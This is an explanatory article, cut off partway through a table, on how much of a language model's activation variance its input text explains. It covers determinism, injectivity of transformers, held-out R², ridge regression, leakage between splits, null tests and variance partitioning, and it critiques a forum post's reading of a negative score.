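# How much of a language model's internal activation variance is explained by its input text

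## What does it mean for text to explain activations?

A large language model takes in a text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. In the process, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers often study activations to learn how a model works, and a basic question is how much of their variation one can predict from the text alone. They usually report the answer as a percentage, the share of variance explained.

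In one sense, the input text always explains 100% of the variance in a model's activations, because a trained model produces the same activations from the same text every time, apart from rounding. An unrestricted predictor could therefore get every activation right from the text. Any figure below 100% depends on which part of the text researchers use, how they turn it into numbers, what kind of predictor they allow, and which texts they measure over.

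### From text to activations

Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Each token has its own vector (an ordered list of numbers), called its embedding. The model passes these vectors through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B).

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how a transformer processes text. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Each layer adds two updates to it. One comes from attention, which brings in information from the residual streams at the current and earlier positions. The other comes from a feedforward network, which works on one position at a time. After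 the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into probabilities for the next token.

An activation here is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token position, usually in the residual stream. A model with 32 layers produces 16,000 of them for a 500-token text. In the models discussed here, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the activation at position 50 depends only on tokens 1 to 50, which are its prefix. The prefix includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which the user often doesn't see) and any earlier tokens the model generated.

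### Why the full prefix explains everything

Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that define its calculation, and they don't change afterward. The activation is therefore a function of the prefix, h = Φ(prefix). Randomness normally enters only when software samples the next token from the model's probabilities, and that token then becomes part of the prefix for later tokens.

The remaining variation comes from rounding. Graphics processors add up long sums in an order that depends on how many texts they handle at once (the batch size), and a different order gives slightly different results. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured this effect by running the same texts at different batch sizes. With 32-bit numbers, at least 99.9% of the activations at the end of the prompt were identical to the last bit in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. With bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit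 format, the typical activation changed by about 1% of its length in those two models and by about half a percent in Gemma-3-4B. Variance is based on squared distances, so a 1% change counts as only one part in ten thousand. The noise makes up a somewhat larger share of the variance if all the activations share a large common component, because variance measures distance from the mean, but that share is still small.

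Generated text is only an apparent exception. Once two runs generate different tokens, their prefixes differ, so their activations ought to differ too. Khatri found that in bfloat16, changing the batch size led two runs to different tokens by the twentieth token in a quarter of cases.

Neuroscientists fit much the same regressions to brain recordings, but a brain's recorded response to the same stimulus varies from trial to trial. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) explains that this noise caps the score of any deterministic model below 100%. A language model's activations have practically no such cap, so errors in predicting them from the text come from the prediction method rather than from noise.

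### Can one get back from the activation to the text?

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely give different activations at their last token, so in principle those activations identify the prompt. The theorem covers decoder-only transformers (the backward-looking kind described above) with a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length. Every component must be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. The weights must start from a random distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

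In the proof, the squared distance between two prompts' activations is a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. A single setting of the weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first case, and such a setting is easy to construct. Random initial weights therefore give the two prompts identical activations with probability zero, and gradient descent keeps that probability at zero because it can't concentrate a spread-out distribution of weights on a set with no volume. Exceptions have to be constructed deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens exactly the same embedding, which makes their activations identical.

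von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the argument to every layer and to smooth versions of Adam, a common training method. Gradient clipping and low-precision training steps fall outside the proof, and developers use both, so for actual models the case is partly empirical. It is a good case. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about five billion pairs of prompts across several models and found no two with the same activation. von Strauss found none either in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, except for a small number after rounding the activations to 4 bits.

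Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered texts in practice. Their algorithm takes the activations at all positions of one layer and works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the activation there. It rebuilt 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small's activations without error. Recovering the text from the last activation alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work. The inverse exists only for vectors that some text produces. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are not invertible for arbitrary vectors.

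None of this shows how much variance any part of the text explains. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of prompts that Nikolaou and colleagues found had activations 0.001 apart. That is a thousand times their threshold for a collision, so the prompts are easy to distinguish. But a word that changes the activation this little can be perfectly recoverable from it and still contribute almost nothing to the variance.

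### The score

To measure the share, researchers collect activations on many texts, fit a predictor on some of the texts, and test it on the others. The score is the held-out R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \hat h_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

Here $h_i$ is an activation from a held-out text, $\hat h_i$ is the prediction for it, and $\bar h$ is the mean activation over the training texts. The double bars denote the length of a vector, so the numerator is the sum of squared errors and the denominator is the sum of squared distances from the mean. *The out-of-sample R²* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) describes the score as a comparison between a predictor that uses the available information and one that always predicts the mean. A perfect predictor scores 1, one that does only as well as the mean scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

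The regression predicts the activation from the text. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) do this for single properties of an input. They regress the activations on the property, test the fit on separate data, and call the result the variance that the property explains. A probe, the more familiar tool, instead predicts a property of the text from the activation. The two methods can give very different results, because a probe may predict a property almost perfectly from a single low-variance direction while the property explains hardly any of the activation's variance.

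Researchers who study autoencoders, systems that compress an activation and rebuild it, call the same quantity the fraction of variance explained (FVE). Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) define it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* as one minus the ratio of the squared error to the squared distance from the mean, after rescaling every activation to length 1. The rescaling matters when comparing figures because it removes differences in length between activations.

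Both versions pool all the dimensions of the vector by averaging the scores for each dimension, weighted by that dimension's variance. A few dimensions with very large variance can therefore largely determine the overall score.

### What a text representation can and cannot predict

Suppose a predictor sees only Z, a stand-in for the text such as the current token, a list of word vectors, or a summary. Many different texts can share the same Z, and the predictor must make the same prediction for all of them. The best such prediction is their mean activation. No predictor that uses only Z can explain the remaining variation among texts with the same Z.

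The law of total variance puts this in numbers. It splits the variance of the activations exactly into the average variance within groups and the variance between the group means:

$$\mathrm{Var}(h) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(h \mid Z)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[h \mid Z])$$

Only the second part is available to a predictor that sees Z, so the highest R² it can reach is

$$R^2_{\max}(Z) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(h \mid Z)]}{\mathrm{Var}(h)}$$

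*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) uses this formula to set reference points for probes, which predict a property of the input. The formula works just as well when the target is the activation itself. Adding information to Z never lowers the ceiling. When Z is the full prefix, activations within a group differ only by rounding, and the ceiling is 100%.

A small example shows the arithmetic. Take an activation with a single dimension, and two tokens that each appear in two contexts:

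| | First context | Second context | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Second token | 7 | 9 | 8 |

The overall mean is 5. The four activations lie 4, 2, 2 and 4 away from it, so the total squared deviation is 16 + 4 + 4 + 16 = 40. The best predictions from the token alone are 2 for the first token and 8 for the second. Each activation is 1 away from its prediction, which leaves a squared error of 4. Token identity therefore explains 36 of the 40, or 90%, and context accounts for the remaining 10%.

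The split is this clean because moving to the second context adds 2 whichever token is present. Suppose instead that the second token gave 9 in the first context and 7 in the second. The total is still 40 and the token still explains 36. But both contexts now have a mean of 5, so context on its own explains nothing, and the last 4 units come from the combination of token and context, which statisticians call an interaction. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) splits real activations exactly in the same way, into a mean, a term for each variable in the prompt, and interaction terms.

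### Four choices behind every figure

The same four numbers show how much the result depends on researchers' choices, most obviously the choice of input. In the original table, the token explains 90% of the variance, the context explains 10%, and the two together explain 100%.

The ceiling also depends on how the input is represented. If the researchers record only the part of speech and both tokens are nouns, the representation cannot distinguish them, and the ceiling drops from 90% to zero. A representation that gives every prefix its own arbitrary code has a ceiling of 100%, but it is useless in a regression because a new text has a code that did not appear in the training data.

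In the version with the interaction, the share of variance explained depends on the type of predictor. A predictor that can only add a number for the token to a number for the context explains at most 90%, while one that can treat each combination separately explains 100% from the same input. Most published figures come from linear predictors, so they fall short of the ceiling wherever activations depend non-linearly on the representation. They also fall short because the data are finite. *Designing for Prediction* (Tipton, 2026) makes this point about out-of-sample R² in general. It measures how much of the true share a particular study recovers, which varies with the number of examples and predictors.

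The share explained also depends on which texts we sample, even for the same model. If we keep only the texts with the first token in the example, the activations are 1 and 3, and context explains all of the variance because the token is always the same. Real models show this effect too. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports how much variance is left after accounting for the current token and the task that the model has to infer from context. That share shrinks as the context gets longer, and it is smaller in later layers. A study that samples early positions will therefore get a different figure from one that samples late ones.

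### A property of the text or of the model?

A high prediction score does not establish whether the structure a text representation captures comes from the text or from the particular model that processed it. The prefix determines the activations only once the model's weights are given, and different weights produce different activations from the same prefix.

A second model might produce 1 and 7 for the first token, and 3 and 9 for the second. The four texts and the total of 40 units are the same, but token identity now explains 10% and context 90%. The full text explains everything in both models, so only the split between token and context depends on the model. If many models had a split near 90 to 10, it would be reasonable to look for the cause in the language they were all trained on.

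There is some evidence of that kind. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, applied the law of total variance to 14 models from three families, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Abrahao grouped activations near the end of each model by the token that came next in the text. Between 79 and 91% of the variance lay within the groups in every model but one, GPT-2 XL, where it was 69%. Size made no consistent difference, and Abrahao suggests that the corpus sets the split. (The next token is not part of the prefix, so no rule says that it must explain everything.)

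Similar percentages are fairly weak evidence, though, because context can explain the same share of variance in two models and still be represented quite differently in each. A more direct test is to run both models on the same texts and try to predict one model's activations from the other's. Whatever the prediction misses may be specific to the model being predicted, but as with any regression, it may also reflect the limits of the predictor and the data.

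## How is the regression run, and when can its score be trusted?

Researchers usually predict activations from text with ordinary linear regression. This is easy to get wrong because activations have thousands of dimensions, text representations often have hundreds, and many studies have only a few hundred or a few thousand texts. A single poor choice can raise or lower the score substantially.

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) is a useful example of the procedure because Barenholtz made these choices carefully. He gave two open models, Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B, names from a published list of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures. He then used regression to predict the models' activations from static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context.

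### Choosing the activations and the text features

The first step is to choose a layer and a token position. Barenholtz read the residual stream at the last token of each name, because by then the model has processed the whole name. The layer determines what information the activation there can contain. Pythia splits 97% of the names into more than one token, so at layer 0, before any attention, the activation for those names is just the embedding of the last token.

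To get one vector for a whole sentence, researchers usually average or sum its tokens' activations. Summing makes the vector depend on sentence length, as Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) describe in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, which used activations from the language model GPT2-XL to predict brain recordings. Even in an untrained copy of the model, a nonlinear step in the first layer gives every token's vector a positive average component, which accumulates in the sum as tokens are added. If the regression predicts summed vectors, any text representation that records length will therefore explain some of their variance, even if it captures nothing else about the text.

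The next step is to represent the text as numbers. Barenholtz averaged the 300-number vectors of the words in each name, which gives 300 features per name. The number of features strongly affects how easily the regression can overfit, meaning that it fits accidental patterns in the training texts that don't recur in new ones.

Researchers then subtract each feature's mean and often divide by its standard deviation. They should compute both numbers on the training texts and apply them unchanged to the held-out texts, so that the held-out texts don't influence the fit. The same rule applies to any other preprocessing step that learns from data. Barenholtz, for example, reduced representations to principal components computed from training items only.

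### Fitting and tuning ridge regression

Put the features of n training texts in a matrix X with n rows and p columns, and the activations in a matrix H with n rows and one column per dimension. Both are centred. Ridge regression looks for a matrix of coefficients B that predicts H well while keeping the coefficients small:

$$\hat B = \arg\min_B \; \lVert H - XB \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert B \rVert^2 = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top H$$

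The squared double bars mean the sum of all squared entries, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the penalty. When λ = 0, the regression is ordinary least squares.

*Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* (Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg et al., 2022) explains why least squares alone is unreliable here. Least squares inverts the eigenvalues of XᵀX, which measure how much the training texts vary along each direction of feature space. Correlated features make some eigenvalues tiny, so small changes in the data change the coefficients a lot. If there are more features than texts, some eigenvalues are zero and infinitely many solutions fit equally well, most of which predict badly on new texts. Ridge regression adds λ to every eigenvalue before inverting. Along a direction with eigenvalue s, it keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of the least-squares coefficient, so it shrinks the coefficients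 most along directions in which the training texts vary little.

To choose λ, researchers try a wide range of values and keep the one that predicts best on data set aside within the training set. Barenholtz tried up to 29 values between 0.01 and 100,000 and compared them by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each training item using a fit to all the others. One fit per λ is enough to compute these errors. In least squares, an item's leave-one-out error equals its ordinary training error divided by 1 − h, where h measures how strongly the item influences its own prediction (Rosset and Tibshirani, 2017, *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*). Ridge regression has an equivalent formula.

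The best ridge penalty is larger when the text predicts less of the activation. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) shows that it is proportional to the noise variance divided by the signal strength. If the text carries no information about the activation, the best penalty is infinite, which shrinks all the coefficients to zero. The regression then predicts the mean activation for every text, and its R² is about 0. Well-tuned ridge regression should therefore rarely score far below zero when the held-out texts resemble the training texts.

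After choosing λ, researchers refit the regression on all the training texts and score it once on the held-out texts. If they change something after seeing that score, the held-out texts have become part of the training process.

Small datasets may not have enough texts for a separate test set, so researchers use nested cross-validation. *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* (2026) describes a typical version, which splits the data into five parts and uses each part once as the test set. Each time, the other four parts supply the data for fitting and a further 20% for choosing the penalty.

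### One score from thousands of dimensions

A regression onto a 4,096-dimensional activation produces 4,096 separate R² values. The pooled score described earlier is their variance-weighted average:

$$R^2_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_j w_j R^2_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(h_j)}{\sum_k \mathrm{Var}(h_k)}$$

Some studies instead report the plain mean or median of the R² values, which can be very different from the pooled score. For example, suppose one of 100 dimensions has a variance of 900 and the regression predicts it with an R² of 0.9, while the other 99 each have a variance of 1 and an R² of −0.5. For the same predictions, the pooled score is 0.76, the mean is −0.49 and the median is −0.5. Setting negative values to zero before averaging, as Feghhi and colleagues did to limit the influence of noisy brain recordings, changes the mean to 0.009.

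The pooled score is the natural measure of how much of the activation's variance the text explains. Rotating the coordinate axes doesn't change the pooled score, because rotation preserves squared distances, but it generally does change the mean and median of the per-dimension scores. Scaling every dimension to unit variance before the regression weights all dimensions equally, so the pooled score becomes roughly the mean of the per-dimension scores. A study therefore needs to report whether it scaled the activations.

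Cross-validation raises a similar issue because R² can be computed separately for each test part. Hawinkel and colleagues distinguish averaging those scores from adding up the squared errors over all parts and computing R² once. Barenholtz used the second method when holding out whole continents or historical periods. Values within a single continent or period vary little, so the denominator of its own R² is small and a moderate error can make that R² very negative.

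### Which texts to hold out

Suppose we collect an activation at every token of 100 documents and randomly assign tokens to the training and test sets. Token 50 of a document might be in the training set and token 51 in the test set. Their prefixes differ by a single token, so their activations will hold much the same information about the topic or the speaker. A regression can then score well by recognising documents from the training set, even if it has learned nothing that applies to new ones.

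Feghhi and colleagues showed how serious this can be in brain research. Their main dataset contains brain scans of people reading short passages, with one scan per sentence, and earlier studies had randomly divided the sentences between training and test sets. They built a predictor that uses no information about the words, only which passage a scan belongs to and which scans lie close together in time. With random splits, this predictor beat GPT2-XL in both of the dataset's experiments and accounted for about 82% of the variance GPT2-XL explained in the first experiment and 63% in the second.

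The type of split also reversed the ranking of layers. GPT2-XL's early and late layers predicted brain activity best with random splits, but the middle layers did best when Feghhi and colleagues kept each passage on one side of the split. Across layers, scores from the two types of split had correlations of −0.93 and −0.76 in the two experiments. Activations lack the slow fluctuations found in brain scans, but a regression can still use shared prefixes to identify a document.

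More recent brain studies hold out larger units. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) held out six or seven whole stories from each fit. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) held out complete scanning runs of about ten minutes.

Keeping training and test documents separate may not be enough if many of them cover the same subject. Holding out whole topics is a stricter and different test, because it measures whether the fitted relationship extends to subjects absent from the training data. Barenholtz's probes, which predicted the coordinates of places from word vectors or activations, had R² values between 0.48 and 0.89 on random splits. The scores fell to between −0.94 and −0.22 when each continent was held out in turn. The representations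 still contained geographical information, but the fitted relationship didn't extend to a new continent.

The split used to choose the penalty should group the data the same way as the final test. If it mixes topics while the final test separates them, the chosen penalty will suit familiar topics and may be too weak for new ones.

### Choosing a layer without the test texts

Many studies fit the regression at every layer and report the best result. If they choose the layer by its score on the test texts, that score is biased upward, because the top-scoring layer probably happened to do well on those texts. Suppose 32 layers all have a true R² of 0.30, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of the 32 scores will then average about 0.34. Real layers are measured on the same texts, so their errors are correlated and the bias is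 smaller, but it is still upward. Choosing the token position, pooling method or text representation by test score causes the same bias.

Barenholtz avoided it by splitting the training data again, 80% for fitting and 20% for comparing layers. Barenholtz then tested the chosen layer once on the held-out names. This would not have worked for the held-out continents, because the data used to choose the layer included places from every continent. For those tests, Barenholtz fixed the layer in advance at 60% of the model's depth.

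Claims about which layer is best also need to be tested on resampled data. Yang and colleagues resampled their participants 5,000 times and counted how often the same layer ranked first for a given brain region. A study of activations could resample documents instead.

### How overfitting pushes the score below zero

Rosset and Tibshirani worked out exactly how much unpenalised regression loses to overfitting when the features are Gaussian and the true relationship is linear. Let σ² be the noise variance, meaning the part of the target that the features can't predict. Estimating p coefficients from n texts adds an average error of σ²p/n at the training texts themselves. New texts have different features, which adds a further (σ²p/n)(p + 1)/(n − p − 1). The total held-out error is

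$$\sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2 p}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2 p}{n}\cdot\frac{p+1}{n-p-1} = \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{p}{n-p-1}\right)$$

If 50 features carry no signal about a target scaled to a variance of 1, σ² is 1. A regression trained on 100 texts then has a held-out error of 1 + 50/49, or about 2.02, and its held-out R² is one minus that, about −1.02. On the training texts, the same regression has an R² of about 0.5, because 50 coefficients can fit half of the noise in 100 examples.

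Now suppose the features truly explain 30% of the variance. The noise variance is 0.7, the held-out error is 0.7 × 2.02 = 1.41, and R² is about −0.41. The score is well below zero even though the relationship is real and fairly strong. The result depends heavily on the numbers of texts and features:

| Texts | Features | R² with no signal | R² with a true share of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | −0.05 | 0.26 |
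| 100 | 10 | −0.11 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 50 | −1.02 | −0.41 |
| 100 | 90 | −10.0 | −6.7 |

Rearranging the formula shows that unpenalised regression scores above zero only if the true share exceeds p/(n − 1). With 100 texts and 50 features, the features must explain more than half of the variance just to predict as well as the mean does. Real text features may score lower than the formula predicts. In simulations with 100 examples and 50 features, Rosset and Tibshirani found the formula very accurate for Gaussian features, but the error from new examples was considerably larger for features with occasional extreme values.

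Adding a penalty to the regression recovers much of the lost R². When there are half as many features as texts and the features truly explain 30% of the variance, the large-sample formula in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* gives an R² of about 0.12 for ridge regression with the best penalty. This is positive but still far below 0.30.

A negative R² also doesn't mean that the predictions run in the wrong direction. If predictions and targets have the same mean, the score depends on two things, the correlation ρ between them and the ratio v of the predictions' variance to the targets' variance:

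$$R^2 = 2\rho\sqrt{v} - v$$

In the example with a true share of 30%, the predictions correlate with the targets at about +0.30. The score is negative because the predictions vary about as much as the targets, which is far too much for such a modest correlation.

### Null tests

A null test repeats the analysis after breaking the link between texts and activations. The simplest version pairs each text with another text's activations and reruns the whole procedure, including the choice of penalty. A sound procedure should score near zero. A score far below zero means the procedure overfits, and a clearly positive score suggests leakage between training and test data. The shuffling should move whole documents, so that tokens from the same document stay together as they do in the real data.

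Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe a test that takes less compute because it shuffles the finished predictions instead of refitting. Repeating the shuffle many times shows which scores can arise by chance. Those scores are usually negative, because with ρ = 0 the formula above reduces to R² = −v. Dupré la Tour and colleagues also warn that with enough data even a tiny effect is statistically significant, so researchers should report the size of R² alongside the test.

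Other analyses remove part of the activation and measure what is lost. They need an additional comparison, because removing that much variance could hurt any probe. Barenholtz subtracted the part of the activations that static embeddings could predict, and a probe became much worse at reading off a place's coordinates. Barenholtz then removed random directions that together carried the same share of the variance and, to check the regression, repeated the original removal with static vectors assigned to the wrong names. Neither made much difference to the probe, so the loss came from the specific information in the embeddings.

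Comparisons between sets of features may need to control for the number of features as well as their variance. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* compared a chosen set of semantic features with two random sets, one of the same size and one with the same total variance.

### Dividing variance among overlapping predictors

A sentence embedding depends on which words are in the sentence, so it shares much of its information with word vectors. Suppose word vectors alone explain 40% of the variance in some activations, a sentence embedding alone explains 35%, and a regression on both explains 50%. The two separate figures add up to 75% because both include the variance explained by the shared information.

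Variance partitioning, a method borrowed from brain research, separates the variance that each set of features explains uniquely from the variance they share. The joint regression explains 50%, and the sentence embedding alone explains 35%, so the word vectors' unique contribution is 50 − 35 = 15%. The word vectors alone explain 40%, so the sentence embedding's unique contribution is 50 − 40 = 10%. The remaining 25% is shared. Yang and colleagues used these subtractions to compare a model's context-free input embeddings with its last layer as predictors of brain activity. The subtractions are meaningful only if all the regressions use the same training and test texts.

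The joint regression creates a difficulty of its own, because one penalty has to serve every feature. Feghhi and colleagues note that ordinary ridge regression can neglect small groups of features, such as a single number for sentence length next to a 1,024-number word embedding. Banded ridge regression gives each group, or band, its own penalty:

$$\min_{B_1,\dots,B_m} \Big\lVert H - \sum_i X_i B_i \Big\rVert^2 + \sum_i \lambda_i \lVert B_i \rVert^2$$

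Dividing each band by the square root of its penalty and then running ordinary ridge regression with a penalty of 1 gives the same predictions as penalizing each band separately. Choosing the penalties takes the most computation. *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* tried 18 values for each of two bands, which makes 324 combinations. A third band would raise that to 5,832. If a band doesn't improve the predictions, the tuning can give it a very large penalty, which effectively drops it.

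Using this method, Feghhi and colleagues found that sentence length and sentence position together predicted brain recordings better than any combination of features that included untrained GPT2-XL. This gave them a simple explanation for why untrained language models had predicted brain activity surprisingly well in earlier studies, which some researchers took as a sign that the transformer design itself resembles the brain.

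Variance partitioning becomes impractical as the number of bands grows, because m bands produce 2ᵐ − 1 separate parts. Dupré la Tour and colleagues analysed 22 bands, which would mean more than four million regressions. They instead fit one joint regression, split its prediction into the contribution from each band, and calculate a share for each:

$$\tilde R^2_i = \frac{\sum \hat h_i\,(2h - \hat h)}{\sum h^2}$$

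Here $\hat h_i$ is the part of the prediction that comes from band i, and the sums run over the texts for one centred dimension of the activation. The shares always add up to the joint R². *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026) uses this method to divide its scores among social, descriptive and visual features of films.

The shares can be hard to interpret when bands are strongly correlated. Dupré la Tour and colleagues give an example with two uncorrelated signals of equal size, u and v, where the target is v and the features are u − v and −u + 2v. The features sum to v, so together they predict it perfectly, but their shares are −100% and 200%. If two bands are identical, the data don't determine how to split the explained variance between them, and the split may depend on details such as where the search for penalties started.

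### A negative score read as proof of orthogonality

*Transformers Have Computational Signatures Orthogonal to Semantic Content*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses a regression to predict internal features from text. Its author wanted to know whether a model's internal state reflects how it processes a text, separately from what the text is about. In the main experiment, the author instructed Llama 3.2 3B to explain simple topics in five styles of reasoning: linear, analogical, socratic, contrastive and dialectical. The author also told the model to write ordinary prose in every case, so that the outputs would look alike.

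The author then computed summary features of the model's attention and of its key-value cache, which stores the results for earlier tokens that attention uses. Ridge regression from the text to 366 of these features gave a median R² of −1.11, and 363 of the scores were below zero. The author called those features "anti-predicted" and wrote that the result confirmed orthogonality.

A median score of −1.11 means that the predictions were much too variable, probably because the penalty was weak, there were too few texts, or the test texts were unlike the training texts. If the features were unrelated to the text, a well-tuned ridge regression would shrink its predictions toward the mean and score close to zero. The author reported neither the penalty nor the number of texts in each fit, but acknowledged that the samples were small. As the example with 100 texts and 50 features shows, weakly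 penalised regression can score near −1 when there is no relationship and well below zero when the text explains 30% of the variance, so a negative score doesn't show that the features are unrelated to the text.

By the formula above, predictions with a correlation of +0.3 with the features and about twice their variance would also score −1.11, so the score doesn't show that the correlation is negative. The count of 363 out of 366 adds little, because the same overfitting would affect nearly every feature.

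The choice of test texts may also have lowered the score. The author's related comparisons held out whole topics. If this regression did the same, a real relationship could easily produce a negative score, as it did for Barenholtz's held-out continents. In a footnote, the author reports evidence of a relationship between the features and the text, a correlation of 0.40 between the texts' distances in meaning and their distances in the internal features. The author also limits the claim of orthogonality there to a smaller set of directions, found by training a network to separate the reasoning styles. The R² of −1.11 describes the individual features, so it doesn't test that narrower claim. A shuffled-text null and the correlation between predicted and actual features would have been much more informative.

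The other controls provide better evidence, though for a weaker conclusion. On held-out topics, a classifier trained on the internal features identified the reasoning style 78% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The same method reached 48% with sentence embeddings of the text and 14% with weighted word counts. So the internal features carried information about style that applied to new topics, and this method could use them better than either text representation. The 14% is weak evidence about the text, because that classifier did 86 percentage points better on its training data, a sign of extreme overfitting. With a different classifier, word counts had scored within two points of the internal features overall, at about 68%.

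A "prompt swap" also tested whether the classifier was simply detecting the instruction. The model received a system prompt calling for socratic reasoning and a user message requesting a linear explanation, and it wrote a linear one. The classifier couldn't distinguish these texts from ordinary linear ones, which is evidence that it wasn't detecting the system prompt. But we'd expect the same result if the internal features reflect the text being written, since that text was linear.

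A commenter on the post objected that it explained too little for readers to know what its accuracy figures meant. The commenter also suspected that the experiment amounted to training a classifier to distinguish two kinds of prompt from the model's internals, and couldn't see how that would isolate anything orthogonal to meaning. In reply, the author pointed to the held-out topics, the prompt swap and the failure of text-based methods on the same task. To support the last point, the author cited the post's results for the socratic style, where the internal features reached 65% accuracy, word counts 45%, and a language model reading the outputs 28%. But word counts did better on the contrastive style, with 95% accuracy against 60% for the internal features, largely because phrases such as "in contrast" made it easy to identify.

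## How much do the current token and earlier context explain at each layer?

The simplest way to represent a text is by its current token alone. The predictor is then a lookup table that stores the average activation at each token across the training texts and predicts that average wherever the token appears in a held-out text. The score is the share of variance that lies between tokens, as in the earlier two-token example.

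The table needs enough examples of each token to estimate its average activation accurately. If a token appears n times in the training texts, the expected squared error on new occurrences is the variance of that token's activations multiplied by 1 + 1/n. For a token seen only once, that is twice the variance. Most tokens in a large vocabulary are rare, so the table scores somewhat lower than it would with exact averages. Pulling the averages of rare tokens toward the overall mean recovers part of the difference.

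### From the embedding layer upward

At the embedding layer the table explains everything, or nearly everything. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, write the activation there as the sum of a token vector and a position vector:

$$h_t = W e_t + p_t$$

Here $e_t$ is a list with a 1 in the current token's place and zeros elsewhere, so $W e_t$ is that token's embedding, and $p_t$ depends only on the position. GPT-2 works this way, so the token table leaves only the variance of $p_t$ unexplained, which a second table of position averages captures. Llama models build position into attention instead, so they have no $p_t$ and the token table explains 100% of the variance.

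After the first attention step, two occurrences of the same token generally have different activations. The exception is the first position in a text, which has no earlier positions to attend to, so its activation depends only on its own token at every layer.

The current token's embedding stays in the residual stream until later updates outgrow or cancel it. The share of variance the token explains doesn't have to fall with every update, since a feedforward network could raise it by amplifying the part of the activation that depends on the token. We therefore have to measure how fast the share falls.

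### What the 2019 figure of 5% measured

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019), a well-known early study, found that a static embedding explains less than 5% of the variance in a word's activations. It studied GPT-2 and two models that read text in both directions, BERT and the older recurrent network ELMo. The texts were sentences from a set of similarity benchmarks, and each word had to appear in at least five different contexts.

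For each word and layer, Ethayarajh collected the activations from all the word's occurrences and calculated the share of their variance along their first principal component, the single direction that captures the most:

$$\mathrm{MEV} = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

The σ values are the singular values of the matrix of occurrences, and MEV stands for maximum explainable variance. Ethayarajh then subtracted the MEV of a random sample of words, because activations in these models tend to point in similar directions regardless of the word. The average adjusted MEV was below 5% in every layer of all three models. Before the adjustment, the average was also below 5% in ELMo and BERT, but it was about 30% in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2.

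The published formula doesn't subtract the word's mean activation first, but the results make sense only if the calculation did. In layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, the activations of even two random words have an average cosine similarity of about 0.6, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. Without subtracting the mean, one direction would therefore hold roughly 60% or more of the total, not 30%.

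With the mean removed, the measure covers only the variation that a token table can't explain, and it gives the share of that variation that lies along one direction. If a word's activations vary around their mean equally in each of 100 directions, the figure is 1%, whether this variation is small or large compared with the differences between words. So a token table could explain 90% of the variance in a layer where the 2019 figure is below 5%.

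Ethayarajh also measured the cosine similarity between occurrences of the same word, minus the similarity between random words. This difference was lower in higher layers of all three models, and close to zero in GPT-2's last layer. Words like "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest values, although they have few distinct meanings. Ethayarajh concluded that a word's activations depend on the variety of contexts it appears in, not just on how many meanings it has.

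### Newer measurements layer by layer

*Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) adds a table with one vector per token to a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds an activation from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. The autoencoder adds the current token's vector to its reconstruction. Each vector starts as the activation the model produces when it reads only that token after a start marker, and training then adjusts it.

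If the current token explained little of the activation, the table would hardly help. In GPT-2 small it improved the reconstruction at every layer they tried, from 5 to 11. They also tested three layers of Pythia-1.4B, which has 24, by replacing the activations with their reconstructions and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting the next token:

| Layer | Added loss without the table | Added loss with the table | Reduction |
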